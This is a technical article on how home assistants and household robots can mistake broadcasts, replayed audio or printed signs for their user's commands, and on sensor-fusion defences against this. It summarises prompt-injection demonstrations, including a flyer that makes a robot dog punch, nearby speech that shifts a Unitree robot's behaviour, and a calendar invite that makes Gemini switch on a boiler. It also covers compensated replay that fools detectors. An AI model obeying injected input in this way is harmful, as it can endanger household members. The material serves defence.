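# Sensor fusion for verifying user intent in home assistants and household robots

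## How a home agent can mistake a broadcast for its user

Home assistants are programs that carry out spoken requests, usually through a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo. They play music, set alarms, place orders and operate other devices in the house, sometimes including the door lock. Household robots also carry out spoken requests, using wheels, legs or arms. They are embodied agents, meaning AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world.

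The microphones and cameras of home assistants and household robots pick up far more than their user. They take in telephone calls, visitors' chatter, the print on a cereal box, and broadcast content, which is speech, pictures or text that reaches the home through television, radio, streaming or adverts. Any input that a system wrongly takes for a genuine user's command is a spoof, whether or not anyone intended it. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision, is one way to catch spoofs. A microphone records the words, and a camera, radar or wristband can supply evidence about who in the room, if anyone, spoke them.

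Suppose a homeowner is watching a drama in the living room, where a smart speaker controls the front door lock. A character says something close enough to the speaker's wake word (the name it responds to) to activate it, and then says "unlock the front door". The owner has said nothing, but the speaker has picked up a clear sentence at normal volume in an occupied room. The owner uses the same sentence most evenings, so a filter on wording can't catch the mistake.

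### From sound to action

*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) describes how the assistants of that time processed a spoken command. The speaker's microphones stay on while a program on the device listens for the wake word. When the program detects a match, the device starts recording and sends the audio through the home router to the provider's servers. Software there cleans the signal, extracts features such as frequency and pitch, and matches them to text. Another program works out from the text what the user wants, checks for missing details, and passes the request to a "skill", roughly a voice app. If the request concerns another device, such as a lock, it goes on to that device maker's servers, which relay the instruction to the device.

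Most of the evidence that could distinguish the television from the owner exists only at the start of this chain. Smart speakers have several microphones, so they can estimate roughly where a sound came from. The raw recording also holds traces of the room and of any loudspeaker that produced the sound. The early steps use little of this evidence. Wake-word detection tests for a sound pattern that a loudspeaker can produce as well as a person can. Echo cancellation subtracts what the smart speaker itself is playing, because the device has a copy of that signal but not of the television's.

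The agent then transcribes the speech into text, which removes the information about who spoke. The text "unlock the front door" is the same whether the owner or a character in a broadcast said it. The lock maker's servers can correctly confirm that the instruction came from the owner's account, but they have no audio to check who spoke.

Language models have since taken over much of the middle of the chain, and they have made the loss worse. An assistant built on one puts the transcript in the model's context (the text the model uses to work out its next step), along with the developer's instructions, web pages, calendar entries and anything else the task requires. The course page for SANS's *SEC536*, a class on testing AI systems, describes how these inputs blend into a single stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) with no visible levels of trust. Security researchers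 call it prompt injection when a system wrongly follows text, speech or imagery in its input as an instruction. A developer can label the transcript as the user's speech, but the character's line then gets the same label.

Robots use this design too. By 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, companies were using language models to turn spoken requests into code for robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and the Unitree Go2, both "robot dogs". Robots can also take in words by reading signs. Dorzhiev's *RIPA* (2026) studied a robot built on ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework. The robot's language model received speech as a transcript and signs as recognised text, and both could carry injected instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes the same weakness to signs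 and posters in robots, drones and self-driving cars.

### The television incidents

The problem first became widely known in April 2017, when Burger King, as a joke, ended an American television advert with a line that woke viewers' Google Home speakers and made them read aloud from the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. Google blocked the clip within hours, but Burger King then aired altered versions that got past the block.

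That September the cartoon *South Park* opened its season with the character Cartman giving orders to Alexa, Amazon's assistant. Electronic Design's *Alexa, Can You Stop Listening to the Television?* recounts how Echo speakers within earshot responded to his commands by setting early alarms, telling jokes and trying to order odd products. The harm was slight because the devices weren't capable of more, but the article already looked ahead to voice control of kitchen appliances and door locks.

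It also describes an early plan for sensor fusion. The chipmaker Infineon had invested in Xmos, a maker of voice processors, and planned to combine its radar and microphones with Xmos's chips so that household devices would ignore the television. Mark Lippett, the chief executive of Xmos, reasoned that a television doesn't move around as people do, and that radar could detect the heartbeat and breathing of someone in the room. Both ideas run into trouble when the owner is watching from the sofa, because the owner is hardly moving either, and the radar would detect the owner's heartbeat even when the voice came from a character on the television. Lippett also suggested that a smart speaker could remember which corner of the room music usually comes from and ignore a newsreader's voice from the same place. That would work better in this case, but it would still fail if someone moved the television,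 and the speaker might refuse commands from an owner standing in front of the screen.

### The robot dogs of 2026

Two security teams showed in 2026 what the same confusion looks like in a machine with legs.

At CyberSec 2026, a conference in Taiwan, researchers from the security company VicOne presented a robot dog running a vision-language-action model, which interprets camera images and chooses movements based on that interpretation. The Taiwanese technology news outlet iThome reported on the demonstration from the conference in *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The dog traced a heart with its forelegs when shown a picture of a smiling woman and took up a fighting pose when shown a picture of a boxer. A researcher then laid a printed flyer over the woman's picture. When the model ran again with the flyer in view, the dog threw a punch instead of tracing a heart, though nobody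 had touched its software or remote control.

VicOne, which sells security for robots, had trained the dog for the purpose. The demonstration therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would work on a robot bought from a shop. The company's chief executive said that a newspaper advert that looks ordinary to a family could act as an order to their household robot. He added that the public register of software flaws has almost no entries for attacks on robots' sensors, which suggests that few manufacturers are tracking them.

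The second team, BT6, used sound as well as images in a demonstration in August at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference. Antipov (2026) describes it in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian trade-press article. BT6 ran a Unitree Go2 with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model, using only the robot's own camera and microphone as inputs. Phrases spoken nearby entered the model's context, after which the system could choose a more aggressive behaviour. The team compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech, and ran a similar experiment with images. It did not steal passwords or alter firmware. According to the headline, the robot attacked a person, but the text supports only a marked change in behaviour and gives no success rate.

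BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. In the first, an outside instruction moves the robot against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's material replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of earlier input. The third class may be the most worrying in a household, since an owner who sees a robot misbehave will shout at it to stop, and the robot receives that command through the same microphone as the earlier input.

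The experiment with sound required only nearby speech, which a television steadily produces, although neither dog was tested in a living room or received commands from a television. If a robot passes all the speech around it to its model, a broadcast can reach the model without a wake word.

### Accidents, mass broadcasts and targeted attacks

A cartoon, a hamburger advert and a doctored flyer all produce spoofs, but a defence against one can be useless against another.

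Accidental triggers happen in everyday use, when a drama contains a sound like the wake word or a guest says a similar name. The inputs vary too much to list in advance, but nobody is adjusting them to get past the defence, so a check that works on average will stop most of them. Some accidents involve no loudspeaker. Edu and colleagues cite press reports of an Alexa device that recorded an intimate conversation and sent it to someone in the contacts list. The voices came from people in the home who weren't talking to Alexa.

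A mass broadcast plays the same sound in thousands or millions of homes at almost the same moment, which makes it the most damaging kind of broadcast if it works, but also the easiest to recognise. With a single copy, a provider can block it everywhere using acoustic fingerprinting, which matches incoming sound against compact summaries of known recordings. The Burger King affair showed the limits of blocking after the fact, because the first airing and the altered versions both got through.

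Targeted attacks aim at one household or one model of robot. They have no earlier copy to match, and the attacker may have rehearsed. Robot makers often build on open-source models, as iThome points out, so an attacker can study a similar model in private. The instruction also doesn't have to be audible. According to Conference Intel's *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents with a Simple Google Calendar Invite*, an unofficial summary of a 2025 conference talk, researchers from SafeBreach and the Technion used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open windows and switch on a boiler. No microphone check would have caught this, because the injected instruction never existed as sound. Google has since added mitigations. Against a determined attacker, a household needs both evidence that is hard to fake from outside and limits on what any one command can do.

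In the sofa example, the character's line is an accident if the scriptwriter was not thinking of smart locks, a mass broadcast if an advertiser planned it, and a targeted attack if someone outside has taken control of what the television plays. Neither the owner nor the lock would detect a difference.

### What a verifier has to establish

Before the lock opens, four questions need an answer.

A liveness check tests whether a voice or face comes from a living person who is present, rather than from a loudspeaker or screen. A presence check, which is easily confused with it, tests only whether anyone is in the room, not whether they spoke. The owner sitting silently on the sofa would pass a presence check, and an agent relying on that result would accept the character's broadcast command as the owner's. A correspondence check can catch this error by testing whether two sensors recorded the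 same event, such as a voice and the throat vibration that produced it. In this case, the owner's throat was still during the command, so the voice must have come from somewhere else.

Software can compare a voice with those of the people who live in the house. A broadcast character's voice would probably match none of them. But a recording or synthetic copy of the owner's voice may match very well, so a match is weak evidence until something else shows that the speaker is live.

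Device-directed speech is speech meant for the assistant rather than for another person. If the owner calls to a daughter in the hall to unlock the front door, the assistant should do nothing, even though the voice is live and belongs to the owner. The same applies if the owner repeats a character's line from the broadcast to make fun of it.

A home agent also has to check whether the speaker is allowed to order the action. A visitor can be speaking live, recognised and plainly addressing the assistant, yet have no right to open the door. A six-year-old who lives in the house may be allowed to switch on the lamp but not to let strangers in. Permission depends on the action as much as on the person, and no sensor can determine it, so someone in the household has to set the rule.

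A system that skips one of these questions can mistake a broadcast for its user. No single sensor provides enough information to answer even the first three, which is the practical reason to combine sensors.

### Measuring the mistakes

Designers compare checks by their error rates. In a hypothetical test, a liveness check scores each command from 0 to 100 and accepts any that score above a threshold. Engineers play it 200 spoofed commands, and volunteers speak 200 genuine ones.

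With the threshold at 50, the check accepts 10 spoofs and rejects 10 genuine commands. Its false acceptance rate, the share of spoofs it accepts, is 5%. Its false rejection rate, the share of genuine commands it rejects, is also 5%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, so it is 5% too. Raising the threshold to 70 reduces false acceptances to 2 spoofs (1%) but increases false rejections to 30 genuine commands (15%).

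If a family gives 20 commands a day and the television produces two convincing spoofs a day, the check at the lower threshold refuses one of the family's commands a day and lets a spoof through about every ten days. At the higher threshold, it refuses three commands a day and lets a spoof through about every fifty days. The lower threshold is tolerable for a lamp, but neither is tolerable for the front door. This is a reason to set the threshold according to the action and to ask for more than one kind of evidence.

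Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A second sensor can reduce both if it catches spoofs that the first one misses. With a suitable sensor added, the combined score might let through 2 spoofs while still refusing only 10 genuine commands. But if the microphone check mistook a good television loudspeaker for a person while the radar detected the owner breathing on the sofa, both checks would pass and the door would open.

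The equal error rate is convenient for ranking prototypes because it gives each a single number, but a door lock can use a different threshold. Small tests also leave uncertainty, since a check that stopped all 200 spoofs could still have a true false acceptance rate as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The measured rate also depends on which spoofs were tested. If they were ordinary television programmes, it is a fair guide to accidental acceptances but a poor guide to attacks by someone who has studied the check.

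## Recognising broadcast and replayed sound

Audio alone can show that a command is a copy of a known recording, or that it came from a loudspeaker rather than a mouth. Either finding would be enough to keep the front door locked when a character in a drama says to unlock it. A command that passes both checks may still be a spoof, and the more often that happens, the more spoofs the other sensors have to detect.

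### Matching a known recording

Amazon applied for a patent on a way to stop adverts from waking viewers' devices in September 2014, about two months before it announced the first Echo. *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017) was also meant to protect Amazon's servers, which could be overwhelmed if an advert during a popular sporting event woke too many devices at once.

Their main tool was acoustic fingerprinting. Each fingerprint is a string of bits that records how a sound changes from moment to moment. According to a 2019 article on the technology news site VentureBeat, Amazon's software divides the sound into short overlapping time windows and overlapping frequency bands, then records the energy in each cell of the resulting grid. For each two-by-two block of cells, it records whether the energy rises or falls as one bit.

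To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the bits that differ. The fingerprints of two unrelated sounds differ in about half their bits by chance. If the incoming sound's 1,000-bit fingerprint differs from a stored advert's in only 150 bits, the sound is almost certainly the advert, slightly altered by the television's speaker and the echo in the room. Turning up the volume has little effect on the fingerprint, because each bit records the direction of a change, not its size.

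The Echo makes the first comparison on the device, using a small set of fingerprints from adverts that Amazon expects to be on air. The set is small because the processor is weak. If the wake word matches a fingerprint, the device doesn't wake.

If the device finds no match among its own stored fingerprints, it wakes and starts sending audio to Amazon's cloud, which has a larger store of fingerprints and can also use the words that follow the wake word. The cloud builds a fingerprint piece by piece as the audio arrives and keeps comparing it with the stored ones. A noisy recording can still match, but the cloud needs more audio to match it.

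Neither store can catch a talk show host's unplanned joke about Alexa, so the cloud also compares each request with a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time. If audio from at least two other customers matches, the system flags a "media event" and examines the request more closely. It also adds the fingerprint to a small cache to recognise later replays of the joke.

Matching in the cloud happens after the device has woken. Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking* describes this happening in 2019, when its reporter played a well-known television clip at home and the Echo Dot woke briefly, then turned itself off. This is harmless if the clip contains a joke about shopping, but the order of events matters if the command unlocks a door. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe's patent allows the device to send audio for checking either before or while it carries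 out the command, and only the first option would keep the door locked.

### How many devices stay silent

The usual figure for the success of fingerprints made on the fly comes from a post that Amazon published just before the Super Bowl in February 2018. The trade news site Voicebot quoted the post in *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn't Wake Up Your Echo*. Amazon said that "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices" don't respond to an unexpected broadcast, although the method "isn't perfect". The quoted passage includes no test results. A year later, VentureBeat gave the same range for Amazon's fingerprinting methods combined. The figure is nearly nine years old, and the phrase "as many as" means it is a best case.

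Some devices will respond before the method can work, because the cloud can only compare recordings once several homes have sent the same sound. If a talk show woke a million Echos, a success rate of 80 to 90% would leave between 100,000 and 200,000 still responding. Amazon can do better with its own adverts because it fingerprints them in advance. Voicebot reported that Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl advert woke no Echos, though the actors said the wake word many times.

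Matching across homes also depends on timing. If the owner streams the drama on a Tuesday afternoon, perhaps nobody else will reach the same line within the same few seconds. A stored fingerprint would help only if Amazon already had the episode or an earlier showing had triggered enough devices. A clip played from a phone in one kitchen, or a recording of the owner's voice, produces a single request with no others to match. A synthetic voice can speak a sentence that nobody has recorded. In all these cases the cloud finds no match and the command goes through.

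Amazon's checks start when a device detects its wake word. A robot that passes all nearby speech to its language model would have to fingerprint sound continuously, which is harder in practice.

### Inaudible marks in adverts

Advertisers who cooperate can make their adverts easier to recognise. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe's patent also describes adding an audio watermark, a signal that people can't hear, to an advert so that any device within range disregards the wake word. The device can detect the watermark without a copy of the advert, so it doesn't have to store a growing list of fingerprints.

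The hard part is detecting the mark after it has crossed a room. *Audio Watermarking over the Air with Modulated Self-Correlation*, by Tai and Mansour of Amazon (2019), explains the problem and proposes a solution. Suppose the mark has strength *w* in a given frequency band, and the loudspeaker and room together multiply the sound in that band by *α*. A conventional detector multiplies the incoming sound by its own copy of the mark and adds up the results across all the bands, giving a total proportional to the sum of *αw*². Echoes make *α* positive in some bands and negative in others, so the terms tend to cancel and the mark is lost in the noise.

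Tai and Mansour repeated the mark in successive blocks of sound and had the detector multiply one received block by another. Both blocks had passed through the same room, so the total became the sum of *α*²*w*², in which no term can be negative. As a result, the detector no longer needed any information about the room.

Music also repeats, so a recurring chord can look like a mark. To prevent this, the researchers inverted some of the blocks in a random pattern shared with the detector. The detector reverses the inversions before comparing the blocks, which restores the mark but scrambles any accidental repetition in the music.

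They tested the method on about 41 minutes of audio containing about 600 watermarks, using echo measurements from 12 room conditions. Detection was almost perfect when the watermark lasted longer than 0.8 seconds. Ten expert listeners couldn't distinguish the watermarked audio from the original. VentureBeat reported that the method also worked with the loudspeaker more than 20 feet from the detector, and that Amazon saw it as a possible complement to fingerprinting. In 2018 Amazon had credited fingerprinting, not watermarks, with preventing Echo devices from responding to its advert.

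A mark is strong evidence that the sound came from a recording, but its absence means very little, because old films, phone videos and recordings made to fool the device have no marks. Marks could prevent a repeat of the Super Bowl problem if advertisers and broadcasters adopted them, but they would not have stopped the Burger King advert, whose makers wanted the speakers to wake.

### Telling a mouth from a loudspeaker

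When nobody has marked or fingerprinted a sound, a detector has to rely on the sound's physical properties. In *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference between live and replayed speech to the loudspeaker, and found that recording and digital conversion added little. A small loudspeaker reproduces low frequencies weakly, typically below about 500 Hz, and its enclosure adds faint resonances at 20 to 60 Hz, which a human voice can't produce. Many detectors look for these changes in the spectrum, which is how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies.

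A detector with a single microphone has trouble separating the loudspeaker's effect on the spectrum from the effects of walls, furniture and distance, so it may work in the kitchen but fail in the hall. With several microphones, it can compare versions of the same sound that have travelled through almost the same space. Amazon had tried a version of this by 2018, according to VentureBeat, using differences in arrival time to distinguish moving sources from stationary ones. Training on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings improved the system's recognition of media sound by 8 to 37%, depending on the type of audio.

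ArrayID is a liveness check that needs no equipment beyond the ring of microphones already in many smart speakers. Meng, Li and colleagues presented it at the 2022 USENIX Security conference in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*.

ArrayID starts from a simple model in which sound weakens with distance. Each microphone is at a slightly different distance from the source, so each receives a slightly different level. ArrayID takes the logarithm of the level at every microphone and calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how far the values spread around their average. This removes anything that affects all the microphones equally. The result is a factor that depends on the source, multiplied by the spread of the distances.

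That spread is useful only if it stays about the same when the user moves. A ring of microphones can keep it nearly constant, because some microphones get closer as others get further away. Meng and colleagues simulated a ring with a radius of 5 cm, varying the source's distance from 1 to 3 metres and its direction through a quarter turn. The spread varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre with six microphones, but ranged from 0 to about 7 cm with two.

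The model leaves out echoes and treats both the mouth and the loudspeaker as points. But the researchers say ArrayID catches recordings that imitate a live spectrum because neither source is a point, so the sound varies from one microphone to the next differently for a person than for a machine. The case for ArrayID therefore rests more on its test results than on the formula.

In practice the system works through these steps:

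1. It splits each microphone's recording into a grid of times and frequencies, up to 5 kHz.
2. It measures how much each cell differs between microphones.
3. It averages the results over the whole command, because different speech sounds give different values, and reduces them to 40 numbers.
4. It adds measurements of the overall spectrum and of two individual channels, one of them from the microphone nearest the source.
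5. A small neural network classifies the result as live or replayed.

### What ArrayID's tests covered

Researchers can't get raw audio from commercial smart speakers, so the team used two development boards of similar size, one with six microphones and the other with eight. Twenty people spoke 20 different commands from distances of 0.6 to 2.4 metres. The team then replayed the recordings from where each person had been, using 14 playback devices that included phones, tablets, a laptop and portable loudspeakers, but no television. The dataset contained 32,780 samples.

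ArrayID classified 99.84% of the recordings correctly when trained on half the data and tested on the other half. It accepted 13 of 22,539 spoofs and refused 40 of 10,241 genuine commands. In the earlier example of a household that gives 20 commands a day, it would refuse a genuine command about once every thirteen days.

The array's advantage was small on this dataset, where Void, an earlier single-channel detector, reached 98.81%. The gap was much wider on ReMASC, a public collection that also includes recordings made outdoors and in a car. ArrayID scored 97.78% there and Void 84.37%.

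Moving the equipment to another room reduced ArrayID's accuracy only slightly, to 99.30%, in a test with ten people and one phone as the spoofing device. Accuracy was 98.2% when people walked as they spoke and the spoofing loudspeaker moved too. It fell further for new users. When the researchers trained the system on 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, accuracy averaged 92.97%, and for one person it was only 74.53%. Recording some genuine commands from a new user can help. In a separate test, about 51 samples per person, or less than three minutes of speech, were enough for 99.14% accuracy overall.

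Noise reduced accuracy more, from 98.8% with white noise at 45 decibels to 86.3% at 65 decibels, roughly the level of conversation. The researchers acknowledge that another person's voice in the recording would also reduce performance. A television produces both noise and voices, and an owner may well want to turn on a lamp while it is on.

There is less evidence on new loudspeakers. When trained on only a tenth of the data, ArrayID accepted 0.58% of spoofs overall, but 3.15% from one portable loudspeaker and 4.14% from another. Those two appeared in only one participant's recordings, so the system may have had too few examples of them, or they may sound more like a person. The test didn't exclude any loudspeaker from training, so it can't show how ArrayID would handle a television that wasn't in its training data.

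### Better loudspeakers and compensated replay

Most of these cues are imperfections in loudspeakers that manufacturers try to remove. A larger loudspeaker reproduces low notes more faithfully, and one with a more even frequency response distorts the spectrum less. A family that buys a good sound system may therefore unknowingly weaken its assistant's liveness check.

In compensated replay, someone adjusts a recording in advance to offset the changes a loudspeaker will introduce, so that the sound reaching the microphone has nearly the spectrum of a live voice. Wang and colleagues tested this against eight existing detectors using six playback devices. Accuracy fell from above 90% to around 10% for most of the detectors, which means they classified nearly every compensated recording as live speech. For the best detector, it fell from above 97% to about 50%.

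The same team found that compensation, which corrects the spectrum, adds small oscillations known as ringing to the waveform. Their defence, DualGuard, checks for both ringing and an unnatural spectrum. It detected about 98% of compensated replays and over 90% of ordinary ones.

Comparing the signals from several microphones also helps, because an adjustment that gives a recording a natural spectrum at one microphone doesn't reproduce the differences between microphones. Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID against compensated recordings played through three devices. It detected 100% of those from an Amazon Echo, 97.29% from a phone and 92.74% from an iPad. Even the iPad result was far better than those of the spectrum-based detectors in Wang's study, but about one in fourteen iPad recordings still passed, which is too many for unlocking a front door if an attacker can keep trying.

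### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work with microphone arrays has found that replayed speech is much harder to detect in unfamiliar rooms than ArrayID's test suggested. *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025) describes M-ALRAD, a neural network that learns how to combine the microphones' signals for each recording and then classifies the first second of sound. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026), by the same researchers, tests a smaller network, with about 6,000 adjustable values instead of 300,000. Its input is a map of how much sound energy arrives from each direction, on the reasoning that a head and a loudspeaker radiate sound differently.

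They tested both on ReMASC, which has 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed recordings from four microphone arrays. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) describes ReMASC's two indoor settings as a quiet room with varying positions and a noisy room with fixed positions. The table gives the equal error rates for each room, first with that room in the training data and then without it. The baseline is the detector that ReMASC's creators published with the dataset.

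| Detector | Quiet room, familiar | Quiet room, new | Noisy room, familiar | Noisy room, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMASC baseline | 17.4% | 39.9% | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| M-ALRAD (2025) | 5.8% | 20.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Acoustic maps (2026) | 19.2% | 41.6% | 11.9% | 28.3% |

M-ALRAD is clearly the best of these, but with an error rate of 20.3% it would refuse about four of the family's 20 daily commands and accept about one spoof in five. In a new quiet room, the acoustic maps perform close to guessing, which would give an error rate of 50%. A manufacturer can't train a detector in every customer's living room, so the relevant columns are those for new rooms. ArrayID's better result came from an easier test, with the same kind of equipment and a familiar phone.

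Extra microphones didn't reliably help either. M-ALRAD's error rate was 5.2% on the two-microphone array and 14.2% on the seven-microphone array, whereas the acoustic maps did best with six microphones. These comparisons all come from one dataset, which Neri and Virtanen describe as the only public one with real multi-channel replay recordings.

Recent work on deepfakes shows why a detector of synthetic speech is no substitute for a liveness check. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played real and synthetic speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Playback hid the traces of synthesis, which raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Retraining with the rooms' measured echoes lowered it only to about 11%. The detector still labelled replayed human speech as genuine about 98% of the time. That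 is correct for a deepfake detector, since a person did once say the words, but a home assistant that relied on it would accept the voice of an actor on television.

*EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) is a dataset that treats replayed human speech as a separate category. It contains more than 120 hours of audio from over 13,000 speakers. Models trained on older datasets averaged 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio. Even for models trained on EchoFake, replayed human speech, which includes most broadcast dialogue, was particularly hard to detect because it has no synthetic flaws and closely resembles live speech.

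*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector trained to classify separately whether a voice is human or machine-generated and whether the sound came through a loudspeaker. On EchoFake's test with unfamiliar voices and equipment, it reportedly cut the equal error rate from 11.86% to 3.05%. A third of the spoofs in that test were synthetic files that had never been played through a loudspeaker. A living-room microphone would never receive such files, so the figure doesn't measure replay detection alone.

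ReplayFactor also performed worse with new equipment. On a Chinese dataset the team recorded with 90 pairs of playback and recording devices, it identified 96.95% of replayed fakes when only the speech synthesiser was new. That fell to 83% when the devices were new, and to about 74% when both were. The microphones were 10 to 50 cm from the loudspeaker in that dataset and 15 to 50 cm in EchoFake. A smart speaker may be several metres from the television, where echoes make up more of the sound it receives, and neither dataset tests that distance.

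## Checking for a live speaker with ultrasound, radio and wearables

Replay detectors judge a command by its sound alone, and they lose accuracy in rooms and with loudspeakers that weren't in their training data. Other sensors can measure the person instead. Ultrasound can detect that somebody is in the room, or which direction they are in, and a sensor on the skin can detect whether their throat was vibrating when the command was heard. The systems described here are research prototypes from 2017 to 2024. They differ mainly in how closely they link a person to the words, which determines whether they would reject a command to unlock the front door if it came from a television drama the owner was watching.

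### Detecting that someone is in the room

*EchoSafe* (Alanwar, Balaji and colleagues, 2017) describes a presence check for smart speakers. When the speaker receives a critical command, it plays a 1 kHz tone for about a second and records the echoes for four seconds through eight microphones. A person standing in the room changes those echoes. The software cuts each recording into short windows, measures how much the sound varies in each window and how its energy spreads across frequencies, and passes the 50 most useful measurements to a classifier. The speaker carries out the command only if the classifier detects someone in the room.

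The team tested EchoSafe in a 6.2 by 3.6 metre area of their laboratory. They ran 200 cycles with the area empty and 200 with one person standing in various places, while students talked elsewhere in the lab. The best version was right 93.13% of the time. EchoSafe needs no hardware beyond an ordinary smart speaker, but the owner has to train it by telling it when the room is occupied. The tone is audible, and the recording adds about four seconds to every critical command.

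Alanwar and colleagues designed EchoSafe to stop a hijacked television or phone from giving orders while the user is out. They assumed that a user in the room would notice an attack from the smart speaker's spoken or visual feedback. EchoSafe would therefore help if the owner went out and left the television on, but televisions are mostly on when someone is in the room. If a television produced two convincing spoofs a day, and someone was in the room for 19 out of every 20, even a perfect presence check would stop only one spoof every ten days. The feedback gives some protection, since an owner who hears that the door has just opened can lock it again, but the door will already have been open for a time.

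### Comparing the direction of the voice with the direction of the user

Besides detecting that someone is present, a smart speaker can require the voice to come from where that person is. Speaker-Sonar, built by Lee, Zhao and colleagues, does this with a small loudspeaker and a ring of eight microphones (*Using Sonar for Liveness Detection to Protect Smart Speakers against Remote Attackers*, 2020).

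The loudspeaker continuously plays seven tones between 18 and 20.4 kHz, too high for most adults to hear. When a person moves, the tones reflected off them change in frequency (the Doppler shift). If the person moves towards the loudspeaker at speed *v*, a tone of frequency *f* shifts by 2*vf*/(*c* − *v*), where *c* is the speed of sound. At 1 metre per second, a 19 kHz tone shifts by about 111 Hz. (The paper prints 155.7 Hz, which is the shift at 1.4 metres per second.) The tones are 400 Hz apart, so a shifted reflection doesn't overlap the next tone.

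Speaker-Sonar subtracts the echoes of the motionless room and calculates the direction of the remaining echoes from tiny differences in when they reach each microphone. A walking person's arms and shoulders can span 20 to 30 degrees at 1 metre, so the system stores a range of angles rather than a single one. When a command arrives, the system calculates the direction of the voice in the same way and accepts the command only if that direction falls within the stored range.

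The system can reliably detect only movements faster than about 0.4 metres per second, and people on sofas hardly move, so it keeps the last direction it detected until it detects the person leaving or until five minutes pass without even a small movement. After that, the owner has to wave before giving a command.

In a real living room, with the spoofing loudspeaker 135 degrees from the user, Speaker-Sonar rejected an average of 95.5% of spoofs at distances of 0.5 to 2 metres. It accepted about 93% of genuine commands in the same trials, so a family giving 20 commands a day would have one or two refused. Tests with 11 volunteers gave similar results. Overall accuracy dropped to 32% at 2.5 metres and 19% at 3 metres because the reflections were too weak.

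Lee and colleagues also surveyed 411 smart speaker owners. Just over 60% said they spoke to the device from within 2 metres, and more than 80% were willing to come that close for a sensitive command. A 2-metre limit is therefore tolerable for sensitive commands such as unlocking a door, but less so for routine ones such as turning on a lamp.

### When the television is behind the user

Whether Speaker-Sonar would reject the television character's command depends on how the furniture is arranged. If the smart speaker is on a coffee table between the sofa and the television, an owner on the sofa and the television are in opposite directions from it, so the system should reject the command easily.

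Suppose instead that the smart speaker is on a shelf 1.5 metres behind the owner and the television is 3 metres in front of the owner, with all three in a line. The character's voice arrives from the direction where Speaker-Sonar last detected the owner, so the system accepts it and the door opens. Moving the television half a metre to one side changes its direction from the smart speaker by only about 6 degrees. Speaker-Sonar rejected about 90% of spoofs when the user and the sound source were 20 degrees apart, and about 80% at 10 degrees, the smallest angle tested. To get 20 degrees of separation in this room, the owner would have to move the television about 1.6 metres.

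Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Speaker-Sonar can't stop a loudspeaker that is in the same direction as the user. They argue that an attacker wouldn't know where the user, the smart speaker and the hijacked device were, and would have few chances to guess, because the system alerts the user and blocks a direction after repeated rejections. This argument is reasonable for a remote attacker but weaker for a television, because the owner sits in the same place every evening, so a television in the owner's direction will stay there.

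A second smart speaker elsewhere in the room would help locate the source of a voice. Each device gives a direction, and the source is where the two directions cross. This would distinguish the owner from a television 3 metres further away. A single device can't measure distance accurately because its microphones are only a few centimetres apart.

### Matching the throat to the words

Presence and direction are facts about where a person is, and a silent person has them too. A correspondence check looks for something that only the speaker can supply. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, used an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement, to record the vibration that speech produces in the skin. Their system, VAuth, fits into earbuds, glasses or a necklace. It starts recording after the wake word and holds back the command until it has compared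 the vibration with the sound from the assistant's microphone:

1. It removes slow movements such as walking and breathing from the vibration signal, then lines up the two recordings in time.
2. It finds the stretches in which the skin was vibrating and silences the microphone recording everywhere else.
3. It looks in each remaining stretch for the regular pulses of the vocal cords, and discards any stretch that is too short for a speech sound or has a pitch outside the human range of 80 to 333 Hz.
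4. It discards stretches in which the spacing of the pulses differs by more than 25% between the two recordings, or in which the two waveforms hardly resemble each other.
5. A classifier compares what is left. If the recordings match, the assistant receives only the sound that survived the earlier steps. If they don't, VAuth ends the session.

In the sofa example, the owner's skin is still while the character speaks, so the second step silences the entire command. If the owner is talking to a daughter at the time, the skin vibrates, but the timing and pitch of the vibration don't match the character's words, so the later steps should remove those words.

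Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, first standing still and then jogging. VAuth matched more than 97% of genuine commands on average, and jogging made no difference. The necklace worked less well for two people because they spoke quietly. VAuth also worked well for four native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Persian, except when the Korean speaker wore the glasses. Users didn't have to train the system because the same classifier, built from one researcher's recordings of 44 English speech sounds, worked for everyone.

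VAuth's false match rate was 0.09% when the researchers compared the vibration from one command with the sound of a different command by the same person. This test is harder than the sofa example, in which the wearer is silent. In a separate test with silent wearers, VAuth never matched the sensor's signal to any of the recorded speech sounds.

The researchers tested whether airborne sound could shake the sensor, though they didn't test a television. Noise at 90 decibels, far louder than conversation, had no effect from more than 30 cm away, and noise at 82 decibels had none from more than 5 cm away. A television across the room is therefore very unlikely to produce a signal like that of a vibrating throat.

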